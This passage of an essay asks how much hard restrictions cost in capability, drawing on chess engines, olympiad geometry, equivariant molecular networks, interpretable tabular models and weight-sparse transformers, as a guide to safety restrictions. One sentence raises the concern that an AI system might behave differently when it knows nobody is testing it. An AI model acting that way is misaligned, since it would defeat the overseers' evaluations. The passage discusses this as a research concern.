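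Stockfish, a free chess program, allows a closer comparison because its developers changed the evaluation function but kept the same kind of search. The old evaluation combined chess concepts that experts had written by hand and tuned through test games. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that had learned to score positions from basic inputs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 games, in which the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is 63 percent of the points, or a lead of about 93 on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. With twice the thinking time and eight processor threads instead of one, the lead was 89. The new version played better even though it examined half as many positions per second, as Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

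The developers deleted the old evaluation in 2023. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) reposts their explanation that it took up roughly a quarter of the code and added only about 2 Elo points. A Lichess forum post describes it as about 250 points weaker than the network, which corresponds to scoring 19 percent in a match. The gap grew from about 90 points to 250, which looks like Sutton's plateau, though the developers also had little reason to keep improving the old evaluation once the network was ahead.

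This is the closest chess comes to a test of a hard restriction. Tuning could change the weight of each concept but couldn't add new ones, much as training in Barron's theorem could only reweight a fixed list of features.

Other hand-made parts of Stockfish have done well. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that Stockfish overtook Leela, a program that learned chess from the rules alone, by putting a network hundreds of times smaller inside a better search. Clever design was only part of the reason, because Stockfish 18, the 2026 version, can train its networks on more than 100 billion positions that Leela has evaluated. But Stockfish 18 also gives its network new hand-designed inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and the developers say these make its evaluations more accurate. These inputs don't restrict the network, which still receives the whole position and can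 learn to ignore them.

### Speech recognition

In the 1970s DARPA, a research agency of the US military, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Sutton recounts that many entrants built knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract into their systems. They lost to statistical methods that used *hidden Markov models*. These models treat speech as the output of a chain of hidden states, each depending only on the one before, and learn the probabilities from recordings.

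The losing systems relied on hand-made rules and features, but the winner, a hidden Markov model, was tightly restricted too. In such a model, only what the current state records can affect what comes next. Deep networks, which are less restricted, later did much better with less built-in knowledge and far more data and computation. Sutton gives no error rates, so his account doesn't show how much the hand-made knowledge or the restriction hurt performance.

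### Image recognition

Early vision programs searched for edges, simple solid shapes or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small parts of an image. Sutton counts these among the methods that lost to more general ones, such as convolutional networks. That example is hard to reconcile with his advice against building in symmetries, because convolution builds one in. Each unit takes its input from a small patch of the image, and the same weights apply at every position. If his argument covers hard restrictions in general, more general methods should eventually beat convolution too.

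For a while, convolution seemed to be losing. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches should influence which. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) found that vision transformers matched the performance of ResNets, a standard convolutional design, with between a quarter and a half of the compute. Hybrids that put a transformer on top of a convolutional network did slightly better than pure transformers on small compute budgets, but this advantage vanished for larger models, much as Sutton would predict.

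Convolutional networks did better in later comparisons. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined existing improvements into a purely convolutional network that competed with leading vision transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) then trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images, using about as much compute as the large transformers. They measured the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs.

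| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Pre-training (hours on TPU-v4 chip cores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

On these figures, the compute multiplier for convolution is about 1, compared with 2 to 4 in the earlier study. Much of the restriction's apparent disadvantage probably came from comparing a new design with an old one. The match is only approximate because the transformer results come from other papers that used a somewhat smaller set of images, and Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' training times themselves. They also warn that NFNets run less well on other chips.

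Smith and colleagues write that their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is expressive enough and trains stably. With that condition, the lesson is no longer an argument against every hard restriction. Convolution meets this condition because a stack of layers can combine information from the whole image, even though each unit in the first layer receives input from only a small patch.

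### A formal language that could not state the problem

In olympiad geometry the restriction was literal, because the leading systems could work only on problems that their formal language could state. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students solve six hard problems for up to 42 points. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, introduced AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for problems about plane figures. It works as follows:

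1. A person translates the problem into the formal language.
2. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules of deduction until it either proves the goal or runs out of new facts.
3. If the engine runs out, a language model suggests another point to add to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again.

The restriction had advantages. Few human proofs existed in machine-checkable form, but the engine could generate 100 million theorems with proofs to train the language model. Its proofs were also readable, since each step followed from an explicit rule.

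AlphaGeometry's language had only nine basic predicates, for statements such as "these two segments are equal" or "these four points lie on a circle". It couldn't express linear equations between lengths or angles, the movement of a point, or a request to find an angle. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh et al., 2025) extended the language to cover all three. The new version also allowed a point to be defined by three or more conditions, where the first had allowed two.

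They tested both versions on all the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which they divided into 50.

| | AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry2 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the language could state | 33 (66%) | 44 (88%) |
| Solved | 27 (54%) | 42 (84%) |
| Could state but did not solve | 6 | 2 |
| Could not state | 17 | 6 |

(Trinh and colleagues gave the first version's coverage as 75 percent, but they left out combinatorial geometry before counting.)

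In both versions, about three quarters of the failures were problems that the language couldn't express. AlphaGeometry2's language couldn't express solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or problems with an arbitrary number of points. These failures are a concrete example of approximation error. AlphaGeometry2's other two failures are more like the monotone networks that can represent a function only at an impractical size. The engine lacks the advanced techniques, such as inversion, that those two problems call for. It could in theory solve them without these techniques, but the proofs would be longer and need more added points.

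A better learner later reached the same limit. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, a language-model agent that works with an engine of the same type. With 0.004 percent as much training data as AlphaGeometry2, it solved the 42 problems AlphaGeometry2 had solved and the two it had tried and failed to solve, for a total of 44, the number that AlphaGeometry2's language could state. The remaining problems mostly require computations that such engines can't express. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (April 2026) still put the coverage of AlphaGeometry's language at roughly 88 percent.

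The benchmark from the original paper doesn't show this ceiling, because the first version's language could state all 30 of its problems. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of them, compared with 18 for the same engine with hand-made rules for adding points, and AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30. The gap between 18 and 25 may mostly reflect how weak those rules were, since *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) solved 28 with better hand-made rules and 25 by adding points at random.

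Language models that write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose had no such ceiling, but in February 2025 Chervonyi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model had each solved none of the 50 problems. That July, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a newer Gemini model had scored 35 out of 42 at that year's olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It worked from the official text of the problems and finished within the students' time limit of 4.5 hours.

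A year earlier, DeepMind had scored 28 points with two formal systems, AlphaGeometry2 and AlphaProof, which needed experts to translate the problems and two to three days of computation. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a general-purpose formal language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains that Lean's library had such large gaps in geometry that many questions were impractical to state, so DeepMind used AlphaGeometry2 for the dedicated geometry problems.

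AI models achieved perfect scores at the maths Olympiad in July 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote had scored 42 out of 42. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies had models with perfect scores.

These results don't show how much the formal language alone reduced performance. The olympiad also covers algebra, combinatorics and number theory, and nobody held compute equal between the formal and informal systems. The 2025 Gemini model had a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints about olympiad questions. This human knowledge came as data and instructions, so it didn't rule anything out. The formal language was clearly a hard limit that kept the geometry systems from solving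 some problems, but it doesn't explain why the general models improved so quickly.

### Formal language as a checker

Formal language has remained useful as a way to check finished proofs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

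1. The statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, is correct, and experts had vetted it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. Two independent tools found that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, including some from third parties, accepted the exported proof.

Two of the checkers each come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The log of checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

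Independent checks matter because a formal system can have bugs. The paper on hand-made geometry rules mentions erroneous proofs from AlphaGeometry, possibly caused by implementation mistakes. An olympiad gold medallist verified the proofs from the paper's own system by hand.

AlphaGeometry's language limited which problems the system could work on, whereas Lean limited only which proofs people would accept. Claude could reason toward a proof in any way it was able to represent, so requiring Lean to check the proof left Claude's hypothesis class unchanged. But a checker needs a precise statement to check against. Mathlib already had one for the Riemann hypothesis, while nobody has an equally precise statement of most of what people want from a safe AI system.

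### How long is "ultimately"?

Nielsen accepts that AlphaZero supports Sutton's claim that general methods "ultimately" win, but complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. The delay has ranged from about eighteen months in geometry to more than twenty years in chess, so the claim gives little guidance to a developer choosing a design for the next few years. In geometry, the formal systems were ahead in early 2024, and general language models had overtaken them by July 2025. In chess, a hand-made evaluation helped to beat the world champion in 1997, and Stockfish relied on one until 2020.

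The choice of examples is another weakness. Nielsen points out that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. Better algorithms have also contributed far more than faster hardware to factoring large numbers. He thinks that excluding such problems because they aren't AI amounts to defining AI as whatever hand-designed methods are bad at. He also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who credits progress on molecules and proteins to combining learning with built-in knowledge. Rezende thinks the lesson applies more where such knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

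*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* argues that Sutton's examples also all have goals that are easy to measure. A game has a winner, a recording has a correct transcript, and people can label the objects in most photographs. General learning needs a signal of this kind, and many real tasks don't provide a reliable one.

### Restrictions chosen for safety

In Sutton's account, hand-built knowledge improves a system's performance at first, but progress later plateaus. A restriction chosen for safety rather than for the task generally brings no such early gain, so if it reduces capability, it probably does so from the start.

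How the capability loss changes after that seems to depend on what the restriction fixes. The old chess evaluation and AlphaGeometry's language both limited their systems to a fixed list of concepts, and both systems fell behind others that could go beyond the list. Engineers can extend such a list, as they did when they raised AlphaGeometry's coverage from 66 to 88 percent, but each extension takes expert work, which doesn't get cheaper as computation does. Safety proposals that require a fixed human-readable vocabulary, such as some concept bottlenecks, look most exposed to this problem.

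Convolution and the rules of chess fixed much less. Convolution imposes a symmetry and the rules of chess define the permitted moves, but both leave the system free to form its own concepts. A safety limit on an agent's actions is more like these, and could reduce capability only slightly if the forbidden actions are rarely useful. However, this generalises from a handful of cases, several of which Sutton picked to make his point.

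None of the contests rewarded guarantees about a system's behavior. Chess programs compete on points and image classifiers on average accuracy, so a rare disastrous error hardly affects the result. A 2026 Econlib reassessment of Sutton's essay describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which scale improves average quality but unpredictable failures persist. If Gans is right, a restricted system could score worse on average than its rivals and still be the better choice where a single failure would be very harmful.

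The successes of general learning also give little reason to expect that scale alone will produce the properties safety restrictions are meant to guarantee. Self-play improved AlphaZero because every game ended with a result. Developers have no comparable score for whether a system would behave the same way if it knew nobody was testing it, so extra computation can't improve that property the way it improved AlphaZero's chess.

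## When does a restriction cost little, or even help?

A symmetry is the kind of restriction most likely to leave a system's capability intact. For example, a molecule's energy doesn't change when the molecule rotates. The correct formula for the energy therefore has that symmetry, so restricting a system to functions with the same symmetry doesn't exclude it. Researchers disagree about whether building in the symmetry is still worthwhile once a network has enough data and compute to learn it. Sutton advised researchers to leave out even simple symmetries.

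### Why a true restriction adds no approximation error

The true energy f(x) of an arrangement of atoms x stays the same under any rotation R, so f(Rx) = f(x). Any model h that ignores this symmetry can be made symmetric by averaging its predictions over every rotation of the input. The correct answer is the same at every rotation, so the averaged model's error is the average of h's errors. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the averaged model's mean squared error is no higher than h's. For example, if h is 3 units too high in one orientation and 1 unit too low in another, its mean squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The averaged prediction is 1 unit too high in both, so its mean squared error is 1.

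Every asymmetric model therefore has a symmetric counterpart that is at least as good, provided that all orientations are equally likely and the restricted class contains the counterpart. The second condition can fail. Many equivariant networks describe directions with spherical harmonics, a series of wave patterns on a sphere, and cut the series off at a chosen level of detail. Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) point out in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* that such a network may have too few terms to represent very sharp dependence on angle. A network that correctly enforces the symmetry of molecules can therefore also impose a limit on angular detail that doesn't hold for them.

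Whether a task has a symmetry also depends on what the input contains. Gravity pulls objects in one direction, so rotating a scene of falling objects doesn't simply rotate the result. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by including the direction of gravity in the input and rotating it with everything else.

The remaining drawback is compute, because symmetric networks often do more arithmetic per example or use chips less efficiently. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to comparing architectures in particle physics, notes that developers could instead use the extra compute to train a less compute-intensive network on more data. A built-in symmetry is worth having at scale only if it lowers the loss by more than that alternative would.

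### Equal compute on a simulated task

The early evidence for built-in symmetry came from small data sets. NequIP (2022) is a network that predicts the forces between atoms. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, describes NequIP's best-known result, in which it learned from 133 arrangements of water and ice about as well as an earlier model had from 133,500. *Position* cautions that this was the best case on a single system, and that the two models differed in more than symmetry. It gives more weight to a controlled test in which NequIP's developers varied only how much directional information the network carried internally. The error fell faster with added data when the network carried directional information.

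Brehmer and colleagues tested whether such an advantage persists when data is plentiful. They compared an ordinary transformer with one that has symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts in space built in, and kept the two designs otherwise as similar as they could. Both models had to predict how three to ten rigid objects would move as they fell and collided in a physics simulator.

With few training scenes, the equivariant transformer did much better than the ordinary one. But *data augmentation*, which means turning and shifting the training scenes at random, could close this gap. After thousands of passes through the data, the ordinary transformer learned as much from each scene as the equivariant one.

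When each scene appeared only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer kept an advantage. Its loss was about half that of the ordinary transformer at every compute budget from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. On the fitted curves, the ordinary transformer would need about 12 times as much compute to match the loss the equivariant one reaches with 10^18 operations.

These are counts of nominal operations, however, and the equivariant version used the chips less efficiently. Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same nominal count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. On their hardware and software, that could cancel most of the saving.

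The experiment also can't show whether the equivariant transformer's advantage lasts as compute grows. The fitted scaling exponents were 0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one. If these values were exact, the curves would cross at about 10^27 operations, after which the ordinary transformer would be better. But the 95 percent ranges for the two exponents overlap almost completely, and 10^27 is a hundred million times the largest compute budget tested.

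Even the "ordinary" transformer had some hard restrictions. It treated the pieces of a scene as an unordered set, and its last step moved each object as a rigid whole. Brehmer and colleagues found in preliminary tests that enforcing rigidity improved performance substantially. The comparison is therefore between two restricted systems, one with an additional symmetry.

### Better exponents with symmetry built in

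Most of the later evidence comes from *interatomic potentials*, networks that take the types and positions of atoms and predict the energy of the arrangement and the force on each atom. They replace quantum-mechanical calculations that are accurate but slow. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and the forces rotate with it.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four message-passing architectures on 34 million molecular samples in a single pass. These networks repeatedly update their description of each atom using the descriptions of nearby atoms.

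| Network | Treatment of rotation | Compute exponent | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | Nothing built in | 0.142 | 28% |
| MC-EGNN | Symmetric, using vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Symmetric, using distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Symmetric, using more detailed directional features | 0.403 | 60% |

The plain network would need nearly 700 times the compute to gain as much as eSEN does from ten times. The four ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of nominal operations, so slower hardware performance doesn't explain the result.

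They also tried a soft version of the restriction, adding a penalty to the plain network's loss for wrong answers on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. Training then took six times as much compute and the compute exponent didn't change, so at equal compute the penalised network did worse than the plain one. They tried only one kind of penalty at one strength, but the result goes against the general expectation, which Wilson shares, that a soft preference will do about as well as a hard limit when the assumption behind it is right.

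Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that developers shouldn't leave a network to discover symmetry for itself, especially at scale. Their table supports a narrower conclusion, because much of the improvement seems to come from a richer set of functions inside the restriction. Going from no symmetry to the simplest symmetric network improves the exponent by only 0.031. The last three networks in the table all respect rotational symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403, so symmetry alone can't account for the range. Within eSEN, allowing finer directional features also improved the exponent, and that change lets the network represent more functions.

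### A transformer with no built-in physics

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, took the opposite approach. They trained the standard transformer from the Llama 2 language model on raw atomic coordinates, without specifying which atoms were neighbours. The model had a billion parameters, and its training data was 4 million randomly rotated molecular samples. They compared it with an eSEN network of 6 million parameters, trained on the same samples with about the same compute.

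The transformer's energy error was 9 percent lower than eSEN's, but its force error was 41 percent higher. Kreiman and colleagues describe this as competitive, which is fair for energy but overstates the force result. The transformer had more than 150 times as many parameters as eSEN, yet it was faster because chips and software suit transformers so well. It took 17 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 26 for eSEN.

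It had also largely learned the symmetry. The researchers compared the forces it predicted for a rotated molecule with its original predictions rotated by the same amount. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means the forces point in exactly the same directions. In short simulations of ten molecules, its distances between atoms were closer than eSEN's to those from a larger reference model. This is encouraging, although ten molecules is a small test.

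Qu and colleagues, who worked at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, went further up in scale with a network called AllScAIP. It also leaves rotational symmetry to be learned, and they trained it on as many as 102 million samples. The table sets its results beside those of Kreiman and colleagues. Only the first pair had matched training compute, and the two pairs measure energy differently. (Qu and colleagues note that a software bug inflated the per-atom energy errors of every model.)

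| Training samples | Network | Symmetry built in? | Energy error | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | eSEN, small | Yes | 130 meV | 13.0 |
| 4 million | Transformer | No | 118 meV | 18.4 |
| 102 million | eSEN, medium | Yes | 0.84 meV per atom | 4.76 |
| 102 million | AllScAIP, medium | No | 0.64 meV per atom | 5.24 |

In both pairs, the network without built-in symmetry is better at energies and worse at forces. Its disadvantage on forces is 10 percent in the second pair. AllScAIP is a more specialised design than the plain transformer, so comparing the two pairs doesn't show whether scale is closing the gap.

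Qu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of scale by training AllScAIP with and without two optional inputs, one describing the angles between atoms and the other the distances. With 4 million samples, leaving both out of the medium-sized network raised its force error by 10 percent and its energy error by 8 percent. With 102 million samples, doing so raised the force error by less than 3 percent and lowered the energy error by about 4 percent. The network also ran more than three times as fast without them. The experiment shows that built-in knowledge loses value with scale, but not that a hard symmetry does, because the network can ignore these inputs.

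### Can both results be right?

Kreiman and colleagues found that the plain network's errors were 0.9 and 1.4 times eSEN's. The curves that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted predict a much larger gap. Extended to the roughly 10^20 operations that Kreiman and colleagues used, they put the plain network's loss at about 27 times eSEN's.

Part of the explanation is probably the baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had wanted to test plain transformers but found them unstable on this task, so their unrestricted network was a message-passing one. It passes information only between nearby atoms, and it got worse when they added layers. In a transformer, every atom can draw on every other from the first layer. A low exponent for the first design says little about the second. (Kreiman and colleagues had trouble with stability too. They restarted training with a lower learning rate whenever it broke down.)

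The transformer may also have been compared with an equivariant network that was too small to use the available compute well. Six million parameters is very small for 10^20 operations, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the best size for eSEN grows roughly with the square root of compute. Qu and colleagues list a medium eSEN, trained on the same 4 million samples, with a force error of 6.8, compared with 13.0 for the small one. The medium version used more compute, however, so comparing it with the transformer isn't fair.

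The number of passes through the data is a less likely explanation. Kreiman and colleagues made 10 passes in a first stage of training and 60 in a second, whereas Ngo and Ravanbakhsh made only one. But when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also trained on 1 percent of their data for 100 passes, with random rotations, the plain network's exponent was again 0.14 and the gap to eSEN kept growing.

Settling the matter would require fitting exponents for a transformer and an equivariant network of similar design, on molecules and over a wide range of compute. Brehmer and colleagues made this comparison on colliding objects instead, and couldn't tell the exponents apart. Their result covers only one task, but it makes it more plausible that the large differences in the molecular study come from the particular architectures, and that the symmetry mainly gives a constant advantage.

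Other results are mixed. *The Importance of Being Scalable* (2024), by Qu and Aditi Krishnapriyan, hypothesizes that built-in constraints hinder learning as models grow. Krishnapriyan is also an author of both studies in which unrestricted networks did well, so the three papers aren't fully independent. By contrast, *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026), by Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues, reports equivariant networks that remain accurate and very fast when trained on extremely large data sets, thanks partly to better software. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, advises against any general rule and cites work in which the usual pattern is reversed, with augmentation giving better accuracy on small data sets and one form of built-in symmetry improving faster as data grew.

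At the largest scales tested, networks with the symmetry built in ranged from clearly better to slightly worse than networks without it. The disagreement matters less than it seems for judging how much restrictions reduce capability, because none of these studies found a large penalty for a restriction that is true of the data.

### Laws that networks don't learn precisely

Qu and colleagues left rotation to be learned but kept several other hard restrictions, arguing that some physical laws, such as conservation of energy, are difficult to learn with enough precision. A network can predict forces directly, or predict only the energy and calculate the forces from the rate at which the energy changes as atoms move. The second method guarantees that the forces conserve energy.

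Deriving forces from a predicted energy has a mixed effect on average error. In the 102-million-sample results that Qu and colleagues list, it lowered the small eSEN's force error from 9.9 to 8.3 but raised the medium AllScAIP's from 5.2 to 5.8. A developer who looked only at AllScAIP's average errors would have dropped the method, but its benefit appears in simulations. A simulation applies the predicted forces over and over, so small violations of energy conservation can add up. When Kreiman and colleagues ran simulations with a network that predicted forces directly, the total energy drifted significantly. The drift stopped after they retrained their transformer to derive forces from energy. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the energy-based method wherever physical consistency is most important.

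### What AlphaFold dropped

AlphaFold is the best-known case of developers removing a true restriction. AlphaFold 2 (2021), Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had rotational symmetry built into the part that positions the atoms. It also described each amino acid, the basic unit of a protein, as a rigid piece with a few hinges. AlphaFold 3 (2024) has neither restriction. It starts from random positions for all the atoms and refines them in steps, and its developers randomly rotated the training examples. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* reports that they found the architecture didn't need the symmetry and left it out for simplicity.

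AlphaFold 3 dropped the hinges for a different reason. They suit proteins, but AlphaFold 3 also had to handle DNA, RNA and drug molecules, which have no common set of rigid pieces. A restriction that had done little harm became an obstacle when the task widened. Dropping it also allowed predictions in which part of a molecule had the wrong handedness, making it the mirror image of the real one. In one test on drug molecules bound to proteins, 4.4 percent of AlphaFold 3's predictions contained such an error, even though its developers penalised these errors when choosing among candidate predictions.

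Two prominent systems from 2025 also do without built-in rotational symmetry. Like AlphaFold 3, the open model Boltz-2 leaves it out but keeps "triangle" operations, which adjust the relation between two parts of a molecule in light of a third. Apple's SimpleFold drops the triangle operations too and uses mostly standard transformer layers, with up to 3 billion parameters. These are engineering choices, not controlled tests, because each system differs from the others in many ways. Still, they suggest that for proteins the symmetry has become easy enough to learn that guaranteeing it no longer justifies the extra complexity.

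### Readable models of noisy tables

A restriction can also reduce capability only slightly, even if the assumption behind it is false, when many models fit the data almost as well as the best one. The argument for readable models in fields such as credit and medicine relies on this. The data in these fields is a table with one row per person and columns such as age, income or blood pressure.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that complicated models often predict no better than simple ones when the data columns are already meaningful. She calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. She also rejects adding an explanation to an opaque model afterwards as a substitute for a readable model, because an explanation that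 matched the opaque model everywhere would be the same model.

Her main example is predicting whether a person will be arrested again within two years. US courts have used COMPAS, a commercial score that may draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin and her collaborators used a search method to find a short, readable list of rules for the same task. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, though another opaque model might do better.

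In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr gave a general reason to expect such results. They call the set of models whose loss is within a small margin of the best the *Rashomon set*. Suppose every model in the larger class has a simple model within some distance d. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius d, the simple model nearest the ball's centre must also be in the set, so it is nearly as good as the best model in the larger class.

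A large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee an accurate simple model, because the simple models could all be outside the set. Researchers also usually can't measure the set directly when the model class is large, but Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign of its size. In their experiments, when the Rashomon set was large, several different learning methods tended to reach similar accuracy on the same data.

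Noise makes near-ties between simple and complex models more common. Suppose a model is wrong about the underlying pattern in a fraction e of cases, and chance then flips each outcome with probability r. The model's measured error is e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r, which equals r + (1 − 2r)e. With r = 0.3, a complex model that gets the pattern wrong 5 percent of the time has a measured error of 32 percent, and a simple model that gets it wrong twice as often has a measured error of 34 percent. Whether people repay loans or recover from illness depends on many things the data don't include, so r is often high.

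Measurements mostly fit this account. Studies usually compare *boosted trees*, which add up hundreds of small decision trees, with *additive models*, which add up one curve per column and sometimes terms for pairs of columns. A person can read an additive model from its curves. Rich Caruana and colleagues tested one in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), scoring each method by how often it ranked a patient who had the outcome above one who didn't. For deaths from pneumonia, the additive model with pairs scored 0.858 and a boosting method scored 0.849. For readmission to hospital within 30 days, both scored 0.783 or 0.784.

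The 2019 paper on InterpretML, a software package for additive models, reported similar results. The additive model and XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, both scored 0.981 on credit card fraud. On heart disease, the additive model scored 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851. But the package's developers ran these tests, and XGBoost scored lower than plain logistic regression on heart disease, which suggests that it was poorly tuned for such a small data set.

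Opaque models have improved since then. Noah Hollmann and colleagues' *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) describes TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, it predicts the missing answers without further training. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, its average score was 0.952, compared with 0.822 for carefully tuned boosted trees. These scores are scaled so that the best method on each data set gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so a lead of 0.13 might mean a very small gain in actual accuracy.

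Hollmann and colleagues didn't include a modern additive model in their main comparison. TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets that Nick Erickson and colleagues launched in 2025, includes one, which ranks below both the leading boosted trees and the best of the new transformers. So choosing a readable model probably sacrifices more accuracy than it used to, at least on small tables. A ranking doesn't show how much more, and on very noisy problems the gap can't grow much, because no model can predict random variation.

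Rudin's argument has two further limits. She acknowledges that finding the best simple model can take far more computation and expert effort than training an opaque one. The argument also starts from data columns that already mean something to people, unlike the pixels of a photograph. Whether anything similar holds for language models is a separate question.

### Limits that are false of the task

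The restrictions that did little harm to capability either reflected something true of the task or left many good models to choose from. Developers choose a safety restriction for what it prevents, so it may not have either property.

In Adly's comparison of correct and wrong symmetries, the correct symmetry cut the number of examples needed for 80 percent accuracy from 6,400 to 400 at the hardest setting of the task. The wrong symmetry fell further behind the correct one as the task got harder. It also appeared to do worse than no symmetry, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out that it made no difference.

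A safety restriction can deliberately rule out a real pattern. In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would endanger them. Forbidding the model to treat asthma as a sign of low risk makes it safer. It should also make the model slightly less accurate on the hospital's records, since the forbidden pattern helps to predict them, so a lower score there is expected when the restriction works.

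The molecular studies suggest a way to find out in advance whether a restriction is close to true. The networks of Kreiman and colleagues and of Qu and colleagues were not forced to respect rotation, but both learned to do so almost exactly. A developer could similarly train a system without a proposed safety limit and measure how often it breaks the limit. If it rarely does, the limit probably removes little of value. Frequent violations may mean that training found something useful that the limit would rule out, though the system could also have picked up the behaviour for no good reason. The test requires building the unrestricted system, however, and if that system is dangerous at full scale, developers can run the test only on smaller ones, where the result may differ.

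## What does it cost to make a language model's internals readable by design?

Rudin's argument for readable models relies on data with meaningful columns, and a language model has no equivalent. Between reading a text and predicting the next token, it computes many thousands of internal numbers that nobody chose or named. Researchers can try to decode these numbers after training, but individual units, or neurons, often respond in patterns that match no human concept. One suspected cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

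Developers could instead restrict a model so that its internals are readable from the start. Researchers at OpenAI tried this by forcing almost all the weights to zero, and estimated that such models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones. The company Guide Labs built a model that expresses its predictions partly in terms of labelled concepts, and reported only a small, fixed overhead. A large part of the difference is that the Guide Labs design restricts the model much less.

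### Forcing most weights to zero

A weight is a parameter that sets how strongly one part of a network affects another, so a weight of zero means no connection. In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, and each neuron reads from and writes to all the channels that carry information from layer to layer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which each neuron connects to only a few channels. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

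They enforced the limit at every training step:

1. The optimiser adjusts all the weights as usual, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the procedure keeps a set number of the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and changes the rest to zero.

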